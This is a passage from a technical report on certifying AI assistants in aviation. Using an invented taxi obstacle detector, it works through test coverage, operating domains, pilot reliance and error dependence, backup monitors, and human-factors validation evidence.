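| Dusk | wingtip, crossing, checklist | person, straight, radio call | cart, turn, new clearance | tow bar, apron, none |
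| Night | person, apron, new clearance | wingtip, turn, none | tow bar, straight, checklist | cart, crossing, radio call |

Each cell is one test. The tow bar appears once in every kind of light and once on every surface. But no test covers the tow bar on wet asphalt at dusk, because the test in those conditions uses a cart. The 16 tests cover only 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three values. Covering all 640 takes at least 64 tests, and covering every combination of four values takes at least 256.

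Pairwise testing comes from software engineering, where many faults depend on one setting or a combination of two. The errors of neural networks and pilots may not follow that pattern, but the method is still good at finding weaknesses caused by a single pair of conditions, such as a detector that misses wingtips against a low sun.

A team that missed one obstacle in ten in every condition would still pass all 16 tests nearly one time in five, so a clean result is limited evidence of reliability. Each label also covers a range of conditions, and a detector that works ten minutes after sunset may fail after thirty. Because the tests present conditions one at a time, they do not show what happens when the aircraft rolls from sunlight into the shadow of a terminal. They also give common conditions no more weight than rare ones. An applicant still needs a larger sample that matches real traffic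 to estimate how often the team fails, and extra tests of the combinations that most concern experts.

### Unlisted conditions and narrow domains

One objection to defining operating conditions is that nobody can list every condition that matters. Engineers may record rain, light and surface but overlook a reflective vest, a new style of taxiway marking or a crew on its fourth flight of the day. Treating unlisted conditions as outside the domain helps only if someone recognises that they are unlisted.

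Distribution monitoring helps with this problem because a discriminator can flag an odd image even if no one has identified what is odd about it. Recorded data can later reveal drift, a gradual change in operating conditions away from those the designers assumed. EASA expects applicants to look for drift and assess its effect on performance. Both methods work best for what the sensors capture. If a crew's habits change, the camera images stay the same, so the airline would have to look for the change by other means, such as flight data and simulator checks. The objection is right that an ODD can never be complete, and the applicant should explain in the safety case how it expects to discover what is missing.

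Another objection is that an applicant can make almost any claim true by narrowing the conditions. Suppose that 65% of taxi movements take place in daylight, 80% in suitable weather, 50% at approved airports and 90% with trained crews. If these conditions were independent, the assistant would be available for about 23% of movements. It might have an excellent record on those movements but do little for overall safety, especially if pilots most need help during the excluded hours.

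Under EASA's process, applicants define the operational design domain (ODD) in repeated steps, and EASA suggests that they could stop when the model meets its performance requirements. They can meet those requirements by improving the model or by removing the conditions in which it fails from the ODD. Removing conditions is legitimate during development, but an applicant who does it after seeing the final test results has fitted the ODD to the test. The team behind the landing-guidance use case kept its test images unlabelled until the test phase, which prevented anyone from using them during development. An applicant who narrows the ODD after that phase should have to test again on new data.

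Starting with a narrow domain can be sensible because it limits harm while evidence accumulates for a wider approval. An authority can ask the applicant to state, alongside the safety figure, the share of movements inside the domain and the expected number of exits, since each exit creates work for the crew. An assistant limited to dry taxiways might hand control back several times on a showery afternoon. A slightly lower safety claim that also covered wet taxiways could mean fewer handovers and a simpler rule for the pilots to remember.

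## Calculating how much safety the human contributes

After dividing the task and setting the operating conditions, an applicant has to work out what could go wrong, how serious it would be and how often it may happen. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on large aircraft, describes the usual method. Engineers start with a functional hazard assessment, in which they consider what would happen if each function of the system stopped working or worked wrongly. For the taxi assistant, the list would include missing an obstacle, braking for one that isn't there and steering off the taxiway. Engineers then rate the severity of each failure condition, which sets its highest acceptable probability.

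| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

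The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems. That left one per 10 million flight hours for all systems together. The authority later divided this equally among an assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions, which gives one in a billion for each. The FAA still treats the numbers as aids to judgement, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

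Severity also determines the assurance level, which sets how rigorous the development work must be. In aviation, the levels run from A, for software or hardware whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. These levels matter because engineers don't normally calculate how often software will fail. EASA explains that the probability calculation covers the hardware and the input data, while confidence in the software comes from how engineers developed it.

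Machine learning doesn't fit this arrangement well, because a detector can work as its developers intended and still miss one obstacle in a hundred. EASA therefore wants applicants to choose performance measures that give a conservative estimate of how often each kind of failure will occur. It concedes that relating these measures to the probabilities in a safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

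### Credit for the pilot

Credit for human action is the reduction in risk that a safety assessment attributes to a person noticing and correcting a fault. An applicant can claim it when rating severity, by arguing that the pilot would prevent the worst outcome, or when calculating probability. Claiming it in both places would count the same human action twice. A lower severity rating also lowers the required assurance level. EASA does not yet accept machine-learning components at the two highest levels, so the credit could determine whether the assistant is eligible for approval.

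The FAA gives a crew action either full credit or none. The applicant has to verify that the system indicates the fault to the crew, that they will recognise the indication, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. Specialists review these points and may need simulator or flight tests to confirm them. If they are satisfied, the analysis assumes that the crew will act correctly; otherwise, the applicant has to change the task or the system. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors, so the method gives no partial credit for an action that a pilot would perform correctly seven times out of ten.

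That approach suits an engine fire, which sets off a bell. An obstacle that the assistant misses triggers no alert, so the applicant would have to argue that the sight of the obstacle through the window is the indication. The FAA does accept some natural cues, such as the buffeting of an aircraft close to a stall. But pilots feel buffeting wherever they are looking, whereas they have to look outside to see a baggage cart.

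Assumptions about pilots have received more scrutiny since the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which crews did not counter a faulty automatic system as the manufacturer had assumed they would. The FAA revised its guidance partly because Congress wanted applicants to document failure modes and pilot response times more clearly. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association also set up a review of the safety recommendations, and the twelve topics in GAMA (2023) include assumptions about flight crews and pilot response time.

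### The miss rate of the pair

A yes-or-no answer does not show how much a team's safety depends on the pilot. For that, an applicant can use a simple formula.

Team miss rate = *p* × *q*

Here *p* is the share of obstacles that the AI system misses, and *q* is the probability that the pilot misses an obstacle that the AI system missed. The formula is valid only if the pilot acts correctly on every correct alert.

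If the errors were independent, *q* would equal the unaided pilot's miss rate of 2%. Version A would then miss 1% × 2% = 0.02% of obstacles, or one in 5,000. An applicant would get this figure by testing the pilot and the assistant separately and multiplying their miss rates. But the errors are probably not independent, because the pilot relies on the assistant and some obstacles are hard for both to detect.

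Engineers in the nuclear industry have dealt with a similar problem for decades using human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to make errors in a sequence of tasks. One of its best-known methods is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), published in 1983. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that THERP's rules for dependent errors reduce to one equation.

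*q* = *k* + *a*(1 − *k*)

In this equation, *k* is the person's error rate when nothing has gone wrong beforehand, and *a* is the degree of dependence. THERP offers five values of *a*. These values give the following results with the taxi assistant's 1% and the pilot's 2%.

| Dependence | *a* | Pilot misses this share of the AI system's misses | Team miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 2% | 0.02% |
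| Low | 5% | 6.9% | 0.07% |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 16% | 0.16% |
| High | 50% | 51% | 0.51% |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 1% |

Even low dependence more than triples the miss rate.

These values are a poor basis for a certification claim. THERP deals with successive human actions, so applying it to a person and an AI system is only an analogy. Yang and Park also point out that its five values never had a documented basis. The original handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

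Yang and Park have begun to estimate dependence from experiments in which student operators started up a simulated nuclear plant. Their worked example estimates *a* for eight pairs of actions, with results between about 20% and 100%. Each estimate comes from only 12 to 16 trials, and both actions failed in just one or two of them. Every pair in the example had at least one such joint failure, which probably biases the estimates upwards. They call the analysis preliminary, and it is too small to settle what *a* should be, even for nuclear operators.

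In a newer method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, analysts don't choose from the five levels. They identify how an earlier failure changes the situation for the next task, work out which influences on performance that change affects, and recalculate the probability of error. For version A, the analyst would have to consider a pilot who is taxiing without a warning and has learned to expect one when there is danger. This gives the applicant something to investigate, such as how much time pilots spend looking outside, whereas choosing "moderate" from a list does not.

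Suppose trials find that a reliant pilot in version A misses 30% of the obstacles that the AI system misses. Measuring this rate would take substantial work. In THERP's terms, dependence would be about 29%, between moderate and high. Suppose also that the pilot in version B, who only monitors, misses 60%. Version C has nobody to catch obstacles that the system misses.

| Arrangement | Share of obstacles missed | Missed per million taxi movements |
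|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone | 2% | 20 |
| Version A, if errors were independent | 0.02% | 0.2 |
| Version A, reliant pilot | 0.3% | 3 |
| Version B | 0.6% | 6 |
| Version C | 1% | 10 |

Of the 10 obstacles that the AI system misses, the pilot catches 7 in version A and 4 in version B. If the applicant had assumed that the pilot's misses were independent of the AI system's, the assessment would have credited the pilot with catching almost all 10.

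All three versions do better than a pilot alone, so the case for version C depends on what it is compared with. EASA wants the risk from introducing AI to be no higher than that of an equivalent traditional system, which for taxiing could mean a pilot without an assistant. Version C would meet that requirement, but an airline that replaced version A with version C would miss more than three times as many obstacles. To match version A, the AI system in version C would need a miss rate of 0.3%, which is much harder to prove than 1%.

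These comparisons don't show that 0.3% is safe enough. For a hazard confined to one phase of flight, the FAA divides the probability per flight by one hour, so that a long cruise doesn't lower the calculated risk. If each flight includes two taxi movements and every missed obstacle leads to a collision, version A would have about 6 collisions per million flights. This is within the limit for major failures but 60 times the limit for hazardous ones. Hitting a cart might count as major and hitting a ground worker as hazardous, because the guidance includes people near the aircraft. If one obstacle in 100 is a person, and the system misses people no more often than carts, version A would meet both limits.

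The result also depends on the assumption about alerts. If the pilot fails to act on a fraction *r* of correct alerts, the miss rate becomes *pq* + (1 − *p*)*r*. When *r* is 1%, version A misses 1.3% of obstacles instead of 0.3%. When *r* is above about 1.7%, version A does worse than a pilot without an assistant. False alarms could raise *r*, since pilots who often brake for nothing may start to check before braking. In version B, the equivalent error is overriding the system when it brakes correctly.

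### Low sun on wet ground

Suppose glare from a low sun on wet asphalt raises the AI system's miss rate to 10%, while an unaided pilot still misses 2% of obstacles. If a reliant pilot again misses 30% of what the system misses, version A misses 3% of obstacles, which is worse than the pilot would do alone.

Assistance helps only if *pq* is lower than the unaided pilot's miss rate, *h*, so *q* must be lower than *h*/*p*. In ordinary conditions *h*/*p* is 2, so the assistant would help even if the pilot never looked out. In low sun *h*/*p* is 0.2, so the pilot has to catch more than 80% of the system's misses for the assistant to help. Relying on the AI system therefore becomes dangerous where it misses more than the unaided pilot would.

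One EASA objective is that an AI system should bear "no risk of creating overreliance". Applied literally, this could rule out version A in all conditions, even though outside low sun its pilots miss far fewer obstacles than unaided pilots. A more practical requirement would be to show that *q* stays below *h*/*p* in every condition where the airline may use the assistant.

An average can hide the problem. If low sun on wet ground accounts for 5% of movements, and the AI system misses 0.53% of obstacles the rest of the time, its overall miss rate is still 1%. Over a million movements, there would be 50 obstacles in the low-sun conditions. On average, an unaided pilot would miss one of them and a pilot with version A would miss 1.5. Across all conditions, the unaided pilot would miss 20 obstacles and the pilot with version A would miss 3. An applicant could reasonably argue that the extra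 half a miss in low sun is acceptable because total misses fall by 17.

The FAA would usually not average in this way. If an aircraft is designed to operate in a condition, an analyst should normally assume that the condition is present. The guidance lists accepted probabilities for some conditions, and applicants can propose probabilities for others if they have sound statistics. The stricter approach makes sense for version A because the airline could switch the assistant off in low sun and reduce the total from 3 misses to 2.5. This assumes that pilots go back to missing only 2% as soon as it is off. If habit left them missing more than 3%, they would be safer with the assistant on.

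The right remedy depends on why the detector fails. If the developers had few low-sun images to train it on, more images should help. EASA calls this lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. But if glare saturates the camera and the obstacle doesn't show up in the image, more images of the same kind will help little. The uncertainty is then aleatory, or inherent in the data, and the applicant needs a different sensor or a limit on use.

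### Replacing the pilot's credit with a backup

An applicant who cannot justify credit for the pilot can add equipment to do the same job. In version C, a radar could look for anything solid within the aircraft's stopping distance. If it found something and the AI system hadn't braked, a conventional program would disconnect the AI system and stop the aircraft. The backup could be simple, since it would not have to plan a route or understand a clearance. It would also not need to be very accurate, since catching 70% of the obstacles that the AI system misses would bring version C down to version A's 0.3%.

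The monitor needs its own view of the taxiway. Software that checks only the AI system's output cannot distinguish a missed obstacle from a clear taxiway, because in both cases the AI system reports nothing.

Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper includes this kind of protection under safety risk mitigation. Objective SRM-01 requires the applicant to decide whether gaps in explainability or learning assurance leave enough risk to justify an extra layer of protection. Learning assurance is the set of planned activities that give confidence in a component built by machine learning. The need for an extra layer grows with the AI level and how critical the function is. SRM-02 requires the applicant to put that layer in place, for example by monitoring the AI system's output and switching to a traditional backup.

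EASA allows an applicant to use this layer to compensate for incomplete explainability or learning assurance, but not for a gap in the safety assessment. An applicant who needs the radar to reach 0.3% therefore has to include the radar in the safety assessment, with its own requirements and evidence.

A backup can also fail without anyone noticing. If the radar stops working and gives no indication, version C returns to missing 1% of obstacles. For hidden failures that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome, the FAA accepts a design if the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks is no more than 1 in 1,000. A radar that fails once in 10,000 hours would need a check every 10 hours, which it could do by itself at start-up, but no comparable check will detect that a pilot has stopped looking out.

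False stops may be the larger practical problem. If the radar stopped the aircraft unnecessarily in one movement in 1,000, then over a million movements it would make 1,000 needless stops and catch about seven obstacles that the AI system missed. Setting the radar's sensitivity involves the same trade-off as setting the alarm threshold of an ODD monitor.

The backup's value depends on how often it misses the same obstacles as the AI system. If the AI system misses 1% of obstacles and the radar independently misses 5%, the two together miss 0.05%. A second camera-based detector might also miss only 5%, but if it misses 80% of the obstacles the AI system misses, the combined rate is 0.8%. EASA therefore suggests checking that supposedly independent components have uncorrelated errors. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent.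 Its list of possible common causes includes a sensor that supplies several systems, contamination by fluids, and errors in the requirements.

Errors can be related even if neither system influences the other. Suppose the backup misses 20% of obstacles in low sun on wet ground and 4.2% otherwise, for an average of 5%, and that its errors are independent of the AI system's within each set of conditions. The combined miss rate is then 0.12%, more than twice the 0.05% found by multiplying the two systems' average miss rates, and over 80% of the shared misses occur in low sun on wet ground. A designer can reduce this effect by choosing a backup that sun and water affect less. An applicant can check for it by running both systems on the same obstacles and counting how many they both miss in each set of conditions.

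## Testing people who supervise an AI assistant

In the taxi example, a reliant pilot in version A misses 30% of the obstacles that the assistant misses. A real applicant cannot assume this figure. Someone has to measure it by putting pilots in a simulator, making the assistant fail and counting how often they notice. This is hard to do well, because a real assistant would rarely fail, and pilots watch more closely when they expect a failure.

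### Improving the design, then validating it

Medicine has detailed guidance on tests of this kind. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished formative evaluation, which improves a design, from human factors validation testing, which shows that the intended users can use the finished device without serious errors. In a formative evaluation, designers may use mock-ups, ask participants to think aloud and recruit colleagues. In a validation test, participants must represent the real users and work with the final design in realistic conditions. They must perform every critical task, meaning any task in which an error could cause serious harm. Testers may not ask them to think aloud, because people don't do that in normal use, and the manufacturer's employees may take part only in rare cases.

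The international standard IEC 62366-1 makes a similar distinction but calls the final test a summative evaluation. Regulators outside the United States widely accept the standard, according to *US HFRD Usability Testing* (2023), a guide by the consultancy Emergo by UL.

Suppose six pilots in early sessions overlook the taxi assistant's warning because it appears on a display they rarely check while taxiing, and the designers add a sound. Those sessions helped the designers, but they provide no evidence about the new warning. If a medical device manufacturer skips early testing and finds such a flaw in its validation test, the FDA treats that test as a formative evaluation, and the manufacturer has to change the design and test again. Clearer instructions or more training aren't enough unless new data show that they work.

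Formative work also includes asking users whether they need the product. SafeTeam, an EU-funded project, developed software that warns pilots when a landing approach is likely to become unstable. *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (SafeTeam Consortium, 2025) reports that pilots in focus groups said they usually recognise unstable approaches already and know how to respond. Their answers are a good reason to reconsider the product, but they don't measure how often pilots miss unstable approaches, because pilots can't report the ones they failed to recognise. The FDA uses interviews to supplement observed performance, never to replace it. A better test would compare how early pilots abandon the unstable approaches when they fly the same set with and without the software.

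The FDA revised its 2016 guidance in 2026, and Emergo by UL reports that the core expectations are unchanged. The agency also issued separate guidance in May 2026 on what manufacturers should submit. Lenz (2026) explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* that whether manufacturers should include validation data now depends partly on how long people have used similar interfaces safely, how complex the interface is and whether existing risk controls are adequate. A new kind of AI assistant would have little history of safe use.

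### A test for version A

The participants should be pilots like those who will use the assistant in service. Test pilots would be a poor substitute, since their job is to look for faults. The FDA asks for separate groups when users perform different tasks or differ in ways likely to affect how they use the device. For the taxi assistant, pilots who steer and pilots who monitor from the other seat would probably be separate groups.

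Participants should also receive the same training as real users, followed by a delay before the test, because people forget. The FDA accepts a delay of an hour in some cases and expects a day or more in others. Reliance takes much longer to develop, so a pilot who learned to use the assistant yesterday may not rely on it as much as one who has received correct warnings for six months. An applicant could give each pilot several uneventful sessions before the test, or recruit pilots who already use the assistant under a limited approval.

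Workload should be realistic too. The SafeTeam reviewers warn that repeated use of advisory tools, especially under high workload, may lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output or to miss what the automation missed. They suggest measuring workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate demands such as mental effort and time pressure. For version A, testers could add radio calls, a checklist and a changed clearance. Pilots who only have to taxi will probably spend more time looking outside than they would on a busy evening.

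Testers should plant errors taken from the detector's own record. If the detector tends to miss dark tow bars on wet asphalt, a test in which it misses a bright yellow fuel truck will overstate how well pilots catch its errors. Testers can't plant every possible error. For AI-enabled medical devices, Emergo by UL recommends testing representative examples from each category of output. For version A, the categories might be a correct alert, a false alert, a late alert and no alert.

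A second group of pilots should taxi past the same obstacles without the assistant. Suppose 30% of pilots with the assistant fail to notice the tow bar, compared with 25% of those without it. In that case, most of the misses happen because the tow bar is hard to see, so warning pilots about over-reliance would change little.

| Measure | What testers could record | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
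| Detection | Whether the pilot brakes in time to stop | A lucky late stop counts as a success |
| Response time | Seconds from when the obstacle becomes visible to the first braking | Without an alert, testers must judge when a pilot could first have seen it |
| Workload | Questionnaire ratings, errors on a second task | Pilots give ratings after the event |
| Reliance | Time spent looking outside, responses to correct and false alerts | Pilots can look without noticing |

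The FDA asks testers to record close calls, in which a user makes an error or gets into difficulty but recovers before any harm occurs. If a pilot stopped two metres short of the tow bar, the test would count as a success on the first measure, but testers would still record the close call and try to find out what went wrong.

People should rely on an assistant more in conditions where it is more reliable. In the earlier example, the assistant missed 10% of obstacles in low sun on wet ground and about 0.5% otherwise. If pilots looked outside 40% of the time in good light and 42% in low sun, their behaviour would hardly reflect the roughly twentyfold difference in miss rate, and a single average for reliance would hide this. Relying on the assistant too little is also a problem, for example if pilots ignore correct alerts after a run of false ones. In January 2025 the FDA published the draft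 guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which has an appendix on usability evaluation. Julee Henry, a human-factors specialist at Emergo by UL, interprets the draft as expecting validation tests to address both under-reliance and over-reliance.

### How many pilots

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. This number comes from a 2003 study by Faulkner of 60 people using software. Random samples of 15 of these users found 97% of the known problems on average, and never less than 90%. But these percentages leave out any problem that none of the 60 ran into. If a problem affects one user in 20, a test with 15 people has only a 54% chance of revealing it.

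The FDA acknowledges that the test is mainly qualitative and is meant to find and fix problems rather than to measure how often errors occur. A test of 15 pilots is therefore suitable for finding a confusing warning but provides weak evidence of pilots' miss rate in a safety assessment.

If the true miss rate is *q*, the probability that none of *n* pilots misses the obstacle is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If none does, the 95% upper confidence bound on *q* is the value that makes this probability 5%.

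*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 15 pilots and no misses, this gives 18%. The limit is higher if even one pilot misses.

| Pilots tested | Highest plausible miss rate if none misses | If one misses |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 28% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |

In low sun, pilots in version A had to miss fewer than 20% of the obstacles that the assistant missed, or they would do better without the assistant. A test of 15 pilots with no misses would be just enough to show this at 95% confidence. But if pilots truly miss 10%, a group of 15 would have no misses only about one time in five, so a good design would usually fail the test. With 90 pilots and a limit of 11 misses, the same design would pass about four times in five, and a pass would still support a miss rate below 20% at 95% confidence.

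Each pilot yields about one clean trial, because after the first planted error, such as a missing warning about a tow bar, the pilot knows that the assistant can fail and starts to look harder. Testing each pilot ten times would be cheaper, but even if pilots learned nothing from the errors, ten trials from one person would give testers less information than one trial each from ten people, because some pilots are more careful than others. If the correlation between one pilot's trials were 0.3, 150 trials from 15 pilots would give about as much information as 41 independent ones.

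Testing ninety pilots in a simulator for one condition is expensive, and an applicant might need results for several conditions. Engineers can run a radar or a second detector on thousands of recorded obstacles overnight, which is a practical reason to use a technical backup instead of claiming credit for the pilot. An airline could also insert one unannounced miss into the simulator checks that its pilots already take. It could collect hundreds of trials that way, although pilots would hear about the miss from colleagues and come to expect it. If the airline would use such sessions as training in service, the pilots in the validation test should have had the same training.

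### Wrong advice in image reading

Radiologists often don't find out at once that the advice they followed was wrong, so researchers can test each radiologist on several planted errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions the radiologists were told came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

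| Experience of radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. The comparison doesn't show how well these radiologists would have rated the same mammograms without advice, so it probably overstates how much the suggestions reduced their accuracy. Wrong suggestions were also far more common than they should be in a usable product. The result is more worrying because this should have made the radiologists more suspicious.

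The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effects from 106 studies published between 2020 and mid-2023. Besides the average shortfall mentioned earlier, it found that human-AI combinations tended to gain where people alone outperformed the AI and to lose where the AI was better. The losses came mainly in tasks where people made decisions, and results were better in tasks where they created something.

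The invented taxi assistant is among the less promising cases because it is better than the pilot at a decision task. But the studies varied widely, and many gave people a recommendation to accept or reject, whereas a pilot in version A can also see an obstacle that the assistant hasn't mentioned. Neither the team's 2026 work on generative AI nor the 2025 nursing experiment, both described earlier, gives an applicant reason to assume the problem has gone away.

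### What a reader study can show

The usual evidence for an assistive device in radiology is a reader study, in which clinicians interpret a set of cases with and without the AI system. *Detection of Breast Cancer with Mammography* (Rodríguez-Ruiz et al., 2019) is a typical example. Fourteen radiologists each read 240 examinations twice, once with AI support and once without. The researchers compared the area under the curve in the two conditions. This measure is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen cancer-free one.

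The radiologists scored 0.87 alone and 0.89 with AI. With AI, they found 86% of the cancers instead of 83% and took about the same time. The AI system alone also scored 0.89. The study therefore supports the claim that the software helps radiologists, but it gives no evidence that radiologists improve on the software's accuracy. A hospital considering the tool mainly needs to know whether it helps radiologists, but an authority relying on radiologists to catch the software's errors needs evidence on whether they improve on its accuracy.

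To learn whether readers catch those errors, researchers have to look separately at the cases the software got wrong. If the software missed 15 of 100 cancers, 14 readers would provide 210 readings of only 15 different missed cancers. A study can therefore have many readings but cover little of the range of errors that people might need to catch.

Cancer was also far more common in this study than in ordinary screening, affecting 100 of the 240 women rather than well under one in 100. Researchers include extra cancers because they would otherwise need thousands of cases, but readers who see cancer every few minutes may be more alert than readers who see it once a week.

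Performance in practice can differ from performance in tests. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton and colleagues, 2007) covered 43 US facilities, seven of which had adopted an older kind of detection software. At those seven, radiologists correctly cleared 90.2% of women without cancer before adoption and 87.2% after, and biopsies rose by about 20%. The share of cancers detected rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which could have been due to chance.

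Newer software has done better in a stronger test. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In results published in 2025, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, with a similar rate of false positives and 44% fewer readings. The AI system also decided which mammograms needed two readers, so the trial is good evidence for the whole procedure, but it doesn't show how often radiologists would correct the software in a different procedure.

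### Monitoring the driver

Manufacturers can't choose or retrain the people who drive their cars, so road regulators also require the car to monitor the driver. UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible and must monitor the road and the system at all times. The regulation entered into force in September 2024, according to CLEPA, the European association of automotive suppliers.

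Under the regulation, the car must check whether the driver is physically and visually engaged. If the driver's hands are off the wheel or eyes are off the road for too long, the car prompts the driver to return them. The warnings escalate, and if the driver still doesn't respond, the car treats the driver as unavailable and brings itself to a controlled stop.

Regulators have been considering a draft, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), that would revise how systems detect driver disengagement and judge visual engagement. An April proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would let systems skip hands-on-wheel requests on highway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. The systems would then depend more on the cameras that track the driver's head and eyes.

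An engineer can easily test whether a driver monitor works by looking away from the road and timing how long the warning takes to come. But testers need a sample of ordinary drivers to find out whether the warnings keep them attentive.

The sensors also measure attention only indirectly. Some cars detect hands by the force they apply to the wheel. In a study that the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published in 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla Model 3 for just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. In roughly half of them, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't turning it hard enough for the car to detect. Cameras avoid that error, but they can't show what a driver expects the car to do.

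In three test-track experiments reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), 76 people supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for about half an hour, and then a stationary car or a bag lay in its path. The researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. It seems they expected the car to react and realised too late that it wouldn't.

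Each driver met the danger only once, after a long run of good performance, so all 76 trials were clean. For version B of the taxi assistant, the result means that an eye tracker can't establish credit for the pilot. It might show that the pilot is looking at the tow bar, but the safety assessment depends on whether the pilot brakes.

### Whether explanations help people reject wrong outputs

An explanation might help supervisors who follow wrong advice because they can't judge it. EASA asks for no explanations beyond existing cockpit requirements at Level 1A, but it asks for more from Level 1B to Level 3A. The applicant determines which of the system's outputs need explaining (EXP-10). The explanations must be clear (EXP-11), allow the person to judge whether the decision or action is appropriate (EXP-12), and be valid for each relevant output (EXP-17).

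EASA lets the applicant decide how detailed the system's explanations are, but the applicant has to consider the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's trust in the system (EXP-13). Users should be able to adjust the level of detail where the system allows it (EXP-14) and to ask for more (EXP-16).

The applicant also has to decide when explanations appear (EXP-15). If an AI system can lower the landing gear, for example, the crew should know before it happens, because the aircraft will handle differently. An explanation given during a time-critical situation may be no use. EASA therefore counts training as a latent form of explanation, since pilots who already understand the system can work out why it acted. EXP-18 and EXP-19, described earlier, cover training and timely warnings.

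In version A, an explanation could help the pilot recognize a false alert. If the assistant draws a box around a reflection in a puddle, the pilot can see the mistake. But when the assistant misses a tow bar, it produces no output to explain. A display of everything it has detected would let pilots compare its detections with the view outside, but they would have to do so often enough to notice what was missing, and they would spend more time looking at the display.

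Experiments on explanations have had mixed results. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 US clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed 73% of the cases correctly. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When heat maps on the chest X-rays showed which areas had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the 2.2-point difference could have been due to chance. Some of the heat maps highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the disease, but most clinicians apparently didn't recognize this as a sign that the model was unreliable. The annotations in the nursing experiment didn't help significantly either.

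Explanations can also make people too willing to agree with an AI system. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether or not it was right.

Vasconcelos and colleagues found an exception in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Across five studies with 731 participants, mostly using mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made a difficult answer much easier to check. They made little difference on easy mazes, where checking already took little effort. The box around the puddle saves the pilot work because the pilot only has to look at one spot, whereas a heat map doesn't save a clinician much work because the clinician still has to interpret the X-ray.

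EXP-12 fits this evidence well because it concerns whether people can use an explanation to judge the output. An applicant could test this by showing pilots correct and wrong outputs, with and without explanations, and counting how many wrong ones they reject and how many correct ones they accept. Asking pilots whether they trust the system more would not test this, and higher trust would be a bad sign if they also rejected fewer of its errors.

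### No risk of over-reliance

No test can satisfy Objective ET-02 if applicants take its demand for "no risk" of over-reliance literally. Even with 300 pilots and no misses, a miss rate of 1% remains plausible. Unaided pilots in the taxi example miss 2% of obstacles, so even perfect vigilance wouldn't reduce misses to zero.

EASA's suggested means of compliance are less demanding. EASA accepts reliance on the assistant as long as the user is still able to perform oversight, and rejects it as over-reliance otherwise. Applicants are supposed to verify this in tests. A simulator can show that pilots are able to oversee the assistant, but a pilot who is able to check may still not do it, like the drivers in Victor's study who could see the object and could have braked but didn't.

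A test of ability can use pilots who know that the assistant will fail. To find out what pilots do in normal use, testers need unannounced failures, a comparison group working without the assistant, and participants with realistic experience of the system. If EASA accepts ability tests alone, an applicant could satisfy ET-02 with a system that pilots rely on far too much.

The wording may change. In the November 2025 slides *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller labels ET-02 "Human attachment" and notes that over-reliance is moving to EASA's human-factors guidance. Over-reliance would fit better there, provided that EASA also replaces "no risk" with a limit that applicants can test, such as the 20% for version A in low sun.

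Even a well-designed test measures pilots at only one stage of their experience with the assistant. After approval, they may come to rely on it more, and they may lose skills, a risk that another EASA objective, ET-08, already requires applicants to assess. Airlines could track both changes by repeating the unannounced misses every year and having some pilots taxi without the assistant. With about 360 pilots in each yearly sample, they would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 30% to 40%. Small airlines would have to pool their results.

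## Testing shared control, takeover and remote supervision

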